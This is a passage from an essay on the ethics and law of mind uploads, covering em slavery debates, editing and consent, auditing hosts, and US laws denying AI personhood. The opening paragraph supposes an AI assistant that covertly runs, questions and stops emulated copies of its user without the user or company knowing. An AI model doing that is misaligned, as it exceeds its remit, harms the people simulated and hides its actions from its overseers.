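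A person could also be uploaded by accident. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term mind crime for harm to conscious beings that exist inside a computation, such as people whom an AI simulates in detail to learn about human psychology and then discards. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an AI trying to serve one person very well would probably build an increasingly detailed model of that person, until the model amounted to a full emulation. The assistant might then start, question and stop a copy of its user many times a day without the user or the company knowing. A model that only predicted the user's behaviour, without reproducing the brain's inner workings, might not be conscious. Rules for companies that knowingly host uploads would not cover accidental ones, so inspectors would have to look inside the AI to tell the two kinds of model apart.

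### Conditions for safety from editing

The teacher would be safe from editing only if somebody other than her host could detect it. She might not notice a change herself, because a reset would erase her memory of whatever led to it, and an edit could leave her happy with the result. An inspector who only asked how she was might be talking to a copy that the host had started an hour earlier from a state saved on a good morning.

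A better check would rely on software being repeatable. The host would record everything the teacher perceived and any random numbers the emulation used, and would regularly give saved states to an independent auditor. The auditor would pick ten minutes at random, replay the recording from the saved state at the start, and compare the result with the saved state at the end. Any unrecorded edit in between would show up as a mismatch. The replay raises a moral problem, because a conscious copy of the teacher would live through those ten minutes again and then stop. The check would also create one more place where a thief could steal her file, and it would not reveal copies the host secretly kept.

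The law would have to protect her mind as well as her surroundings, perhaps with safeguards like those Bostrom and Shulman proposed against mental modification. A total ban on edits would go too far, since she might want relief from depression or a reset after something terrible happened. But she would have to consent beforehand, and an outsider could confirm that the host had not already altered her.

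The host could not also be the lawmaker or the auditor. Shulman's paper describes a possible model for the auditors when it discusses how rival states could enforce a treaty. Each state would contribute copies of its own people to joint inspection teams, every inspector could raise the alarm independently, and open-source software would protect the inspectors from tampering. Similar teams could also watch over ordinary uploads, as long as the rivals did not collude.

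How much a country would give up by protecting its uploads depends on whether Shulman or Hanson is right about competition. If Shulman is right, the rules would have to hold in every country with enough computers, because any country that ignored them could outgrow the rest. If Hanson is right, edited and constantly reset workers would have only a modest advantage, so a country could protect its uploads without falling far behind.

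## Would uploads be exploited, and what could protect them?

Even an upload that nobody copied or edited against its will would have to pay for its hardware, and its wages might barely exceed that cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to rent an upload's hardware and utilities, because copying keeps workers from being scarce. He thinks this will happen once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and programmers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In his scenario, most of the money goes to the 1,000 most productive clans (a clan is all the copies descended from one scanned person).

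Ems in this economy work perhaps 12 hours of every subjective day. Most are short-lived copies that start in the morning, do one task that often takes about an hour, and then end or retire. Hanson thinks they will see ending as choosing not to remember a piece of work, rather than as death. Their poverty would be milder than ours, because ems need not go hungry, fall ill or live in dirt.

### Would slavery pay?

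Hanson accepts that some people might own ems as slaves, but thinks low wages would leave little profit in it. His later post *The Future of Slavery* adds an argument from history. Dictating everything a slave did, and enforcing it with pain, was profitable in rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. For complex work, owners usually allowed slaves some discretion and a share of the earnings, because a resentful worker can be careless or sabotage the job. Most em jobs would be complex, and Hanson thinks employers could get as much from an em that owed them money and was free to choose how to earn it as from an enslaved one.

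The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that several of the post's historical statements were wrong. Robin Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, for example, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million in the slave states, about a third of the population. Robin Hanson also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector of the economy.

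His colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Caplan thinks people will feel about as much sympathy for ems as for videogame characters, so the law won't protect them, and that whoever makes the copies will choose docile people. In his view, slave owners have held back mainly because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who set the quota too high would punish people who could never have met it. With ems, the owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death, record how much they produced, and then torture any later copy that produced less. Caplan doesn't find this upsetting because he believes ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder", a reassurance that isn't available to anyone who thinks uploads would be conscious.

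Hanson answered that threats of pain only help with the most routine physical labour. Caplan replied that the research behind this claim studied workers who were free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of death and built a bomb quickly. Those scientists also had privileges that few Soviet citizens enjoyed, which makes the example weaker than he suggests. Hanson also points out that psychologists associate docility most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that the first scans would kill the people scanned, who would hardly volunteer if they expected slavery. But volunteers can misjudge what will happen to them, as Acevedo does in "Lena".

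Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that human owners could keep watch over ems. An em running at a thousand times human speed would live through almost three years between daily inspections. But an owner could appoint other ems as overseers and select them for ruthlessness as easily as it selected the workers for docility.

An example with invented numbers can help show who is right. Suppose a year of hardware for the retired teacher costs 100, her work is worth 105, and she earns the full 105 in a competitive market. An employer that enslaves her must still pay for the hardware, so it gains only 5. If coercion also raises her output by 20%, her work is worth 126 and the employer gains 26. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a wage of 400, the top of Hanson's range.

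| Owner's yearly gain | Wage of 105 | Wage of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Output unchanged | 5 | 300 |
| Coercion raises output by 20% | 26 | 380 |
| Coercion lowers output by 20% | −16 | 220 |

If a free worker earns 105, Hanson's argument works as long as coercion doesn't make people more productive. A 5% fall in output would wipe out the slave owner's gain, and a reader replying to Hanson pointed out that the cost of guards, or a slight preference among customers for free labour, could do the same. But if Caplan is right that coercion raises productivity, competition makes things worse. Slave owners could cut prices by about a fifth and still cover their costs, and the free worker would then earn about 83, too little to pay for her hardware.

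Low wages no longer protect an em who earns 400. Owners would profit unless output fell by at least 75%, so slavery could be profitable even with sullen workers and expensive guards. Ems with the rarest skills would therefore be the most tempting to enslave, and mind theft would be the obvious way to obtain them.

### Changing the worker instead

In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worries less about slavery than about what employers could do to ems' minds. He notes that stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and that their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and its employer could reload it from a saved state if something went wrong. Employers might therefore keep every worker on a simulated stimulant all day, until its mind could no longer wander. They could also take control of an em's reward centres,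 the parts of the brain that make things feel good. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, since a slave can at least hate the work. Even if 99% of people found such treatment horrifying, an employer could copy the 1% who didn't mind.

Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that such workers would lose out to more human ones. Breaks seem to raise productivity whatever a worker's motivation, letting the mind wander helps people notice problems they would miss while focused, and people who build relationships at work often do better than those who only finish tasks. He also thinks Alexander undervalues lives devoted to work, given how much we admire workaholics. But he limits his prediction to the early em era and offers no assurances about the long term.

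Low wages would not protect ems from this kind of treatment. One reader of Hanson's reply imagined an em modified to do the same job with 10% less processing power. That change would save the teacher's employer 10 a year, twice what it could gain by seizing her wages. Hanson may be right that crude tampering would backfire, but an employer that tested changes on many copies, as Shulman describes, would need only one of them to work.

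### Are willing workers exploited?

Suppose nobody enslaves or alters the teacher, and she accepts the job at 105. Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to be ems. Alexander concedes that a utilitarian would struggle to object to a world where everyone is happy working 18 hours a day. If competition keeps her employer's profits near zero, it isn't obvious that anyone is taking advantage of her.

Whether an upload is exploited depends on what happens if she refuses to work. Alexander's review calculates how she could afford to stop. If she saves 5 a year, she has 10 after two years. At 1% interest, that earns 0.10 a year, enough to pay for running her at a thousandth of normal speed for as long as the bank and the data centre last. She would experience about one week every 20 years, but she would not have to work. A slave owner would remove this option by taking the 5 a year, which hardly matters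 to the owner but is all she has to bargain with.

So a low wage is not in itself exploitation if she can turn the job down and go on living. Her consent would mean much less, even at a wage of 400, if her host would switch her off when she stopped working.

### Consent that somebody has arranged

Checking what happens when an upload refuses work doesn't help if the employer has chosen one who never refuses. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) hold that nobody should make a mind work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. They add that consent is not reliably enough, even from a mind as capable as an adult human's. Somebody may have engineered the mind to consent, or one unusually compliant person may have multiplied into "an enormous exploited underclass" because employers wanted more workers like her.

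Editing a mind until it agrees to be exploited is a different problem from copying one that already agrees. An employer who edits an uploaded teacher until she agrees has wronged her, and her earlier self could object. But if the employer finds a man who has always loved obeying orders and makes a billion copies of him with his consent, no earlier self will object. The wrong then lies in the choice of whom to copy and the effect on everyone who has to compete with him. Bostrom and Shulman don't condemn designing minds with particular motives, but they advise against making a mind that will probably suffer, even if it would be glad to exist. They also want rules on copying, partly because anyone who could mass-produce supporters could win any election in which each person has one vote.

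They suggest guarding against harmful edits by letting earlier saved states approve or veto a change after seeing its effects. A trustee might run the teacher's saved state from January, show her how she has lived since an edit in March, and ask whether to keep the edit. This would catch edits that remove the wish to undo them. But the January teacher would have to see honest evidence, and someone would have to decide what happens to her after she votes.

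Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to monitor any hardware that could run a mind, including private computers, to catch abusive hosts. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. Everyone could check its published source code. If the inspector were an upload, however, publishing its code would let anyone copy that person. An inspector running on the host's own machine would also be as vulnerable to the host as the minds it was meant to protect.

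Bostrom and Shulman offer the list "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse it officially. One objection is that the list relies on ideas such as consent and exploitation, which people developed for creatures that evolved to resent servitude. Someone who designs a mind's desires is in a different position from a tyrant whose subjects already want something else. A political campaign could build software agents whose strongest desire is to post its propaganda. Stopping them after the election might feel to them like being denied air, and a right to free speech would be a poor guide to what anyone owed them. The objection is weaker for uploads, which would start with ordinary human wants and resentments, but it gets stronger with every round of editing or selection.

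### One authority or many

Chomanski distrusts any single protector. He argues that if we can't rely on hosts to put an upload's interests first, we can't rely on officials either, because they are the same kind of people. Industry could capture an agency that licensed hosts. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from mandatory abuse reporting and child protection investigations, and he expects adults to feel less affection for uploads than for children. Voters could in principle correct a bad agency, but few would study the details.

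He suggests that uploads hire protection agencies and switch if the service is poor. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated uploads, since each would be a potential customer. They might find uploads being run in secret by watching for unusual energy use. Countries could also compete for uploads as citizens and taxpayers. If the upload is the same person who volunteered for the scan, she could sign a contract with an agency before the scan.

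Chomanski assumes that uploads can earn an income and spend some of it on protection. At Hanson's wages, the teacher has 5 a year left after paying for hardware, so she could not afford an agency that charged 6, and an enslaved upload could pay nothing. Hosts might also be richer customers than uploads, and countries might then compete to attract hosts with lax rules. Having more agencies would also make a leak more likely.

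A central authority could reach uploads who had no money and didn't know that help existed. But it would also have access to every computer that could run a mind, so a corrupt or hacked authority could do more harm than any one host. The law could combine the two proposals by requiring every host to admit inspectors from several independent bodies, funded by a levy on hosts. Emulated animals can't hire anyone, so Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule would suit uploads too poor or too isolated to sue for themselves.

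### What the law offers in 2026

No court has had to decide whether an upload is a person, because there are no uploads. Under existing law, a destructive scan would leave the teacher legally dead. Her heirs would inherit her house, and the company would probably treat her file as its property.

Some American states have made it harder for a court to rule otherwise. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny legal personhood to AI, declare that it cannot be conscious, or do something similar, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported another proposal in September. The usual aim is to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and nobody seems to have had uploads in mind.

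The wording of these laws would probably cover uploads anyway. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to artificial intelligence and to inanimate objects. A lawyer for the teacher could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, since it came from a human brain. The state could answer that she runs on an inanimate object. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant personhood to either or recognise it in them. That includes courts, as the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) points out, so even a sympathetic judge could not declare her a person.

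Utah's personhood chapter does not define artificial intelligence. Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026), from a separate act on AI policy, defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. An upload would fit that definition, although the definition applies only to that act. The teacher might claim to be human instead, but Utah Code (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, and a court could easily decide that software has no species.

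These laws could still change. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, had a court challenge to Utah's law pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). But none of the laws and bills in that survey has an expiry date or distinguishes today's AI from later systems. Ohio's bill would deny AI systems personhood and also declare that none of them is conscious, which could weaken even a law against cruelty to uploads.

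Privacy law offers a little more protection, but mostly before the upload exists. California and Colorado extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California's law covers information produced by measuring the activity of a consumer's nervous system, which would include recordings of the teacher's living brain. An electron microscope scan of dead tissue measures structure rather than activity, so it might fall outside the definition. The law also protects only consumers who are natural persons, and the upload probably would not count as one.

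### Making refusal possible

The protection that would help an upload most is being able to refuse work and go on living. This would be cheap if the upload ran slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the teacher would cost 0.10 a year. But a clan that made a million copies of itself could then cost the public 100,000 a year, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that a universal safety net would need limits on copying almost from the start. A simpler rule would be that whoever makes a copy must first set aside enough money to keep it running, which would make employers more careful about starting workers they meant to delete within hours.

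The money would have to be kept out of the host's reach, and somebody outside would need the legal power to move the teacher to another machine if her host ignored her. She would need legal personhood for this, or at least a guardian entitled to sue on her behalf. Several US states currently rule out such personhood, and no state has created that kind of guardian.

Even then, the man who loves obeying orders would never use his right to refuse. To protect him, the law would need to set minimum terms that no worker could sign away, as it already does for wages and safety in many human jobs. Employers could avoid these terms by sending the work to a server abroad, so enforcing them would take the same kind of worldwide surveillance as controlling copying.
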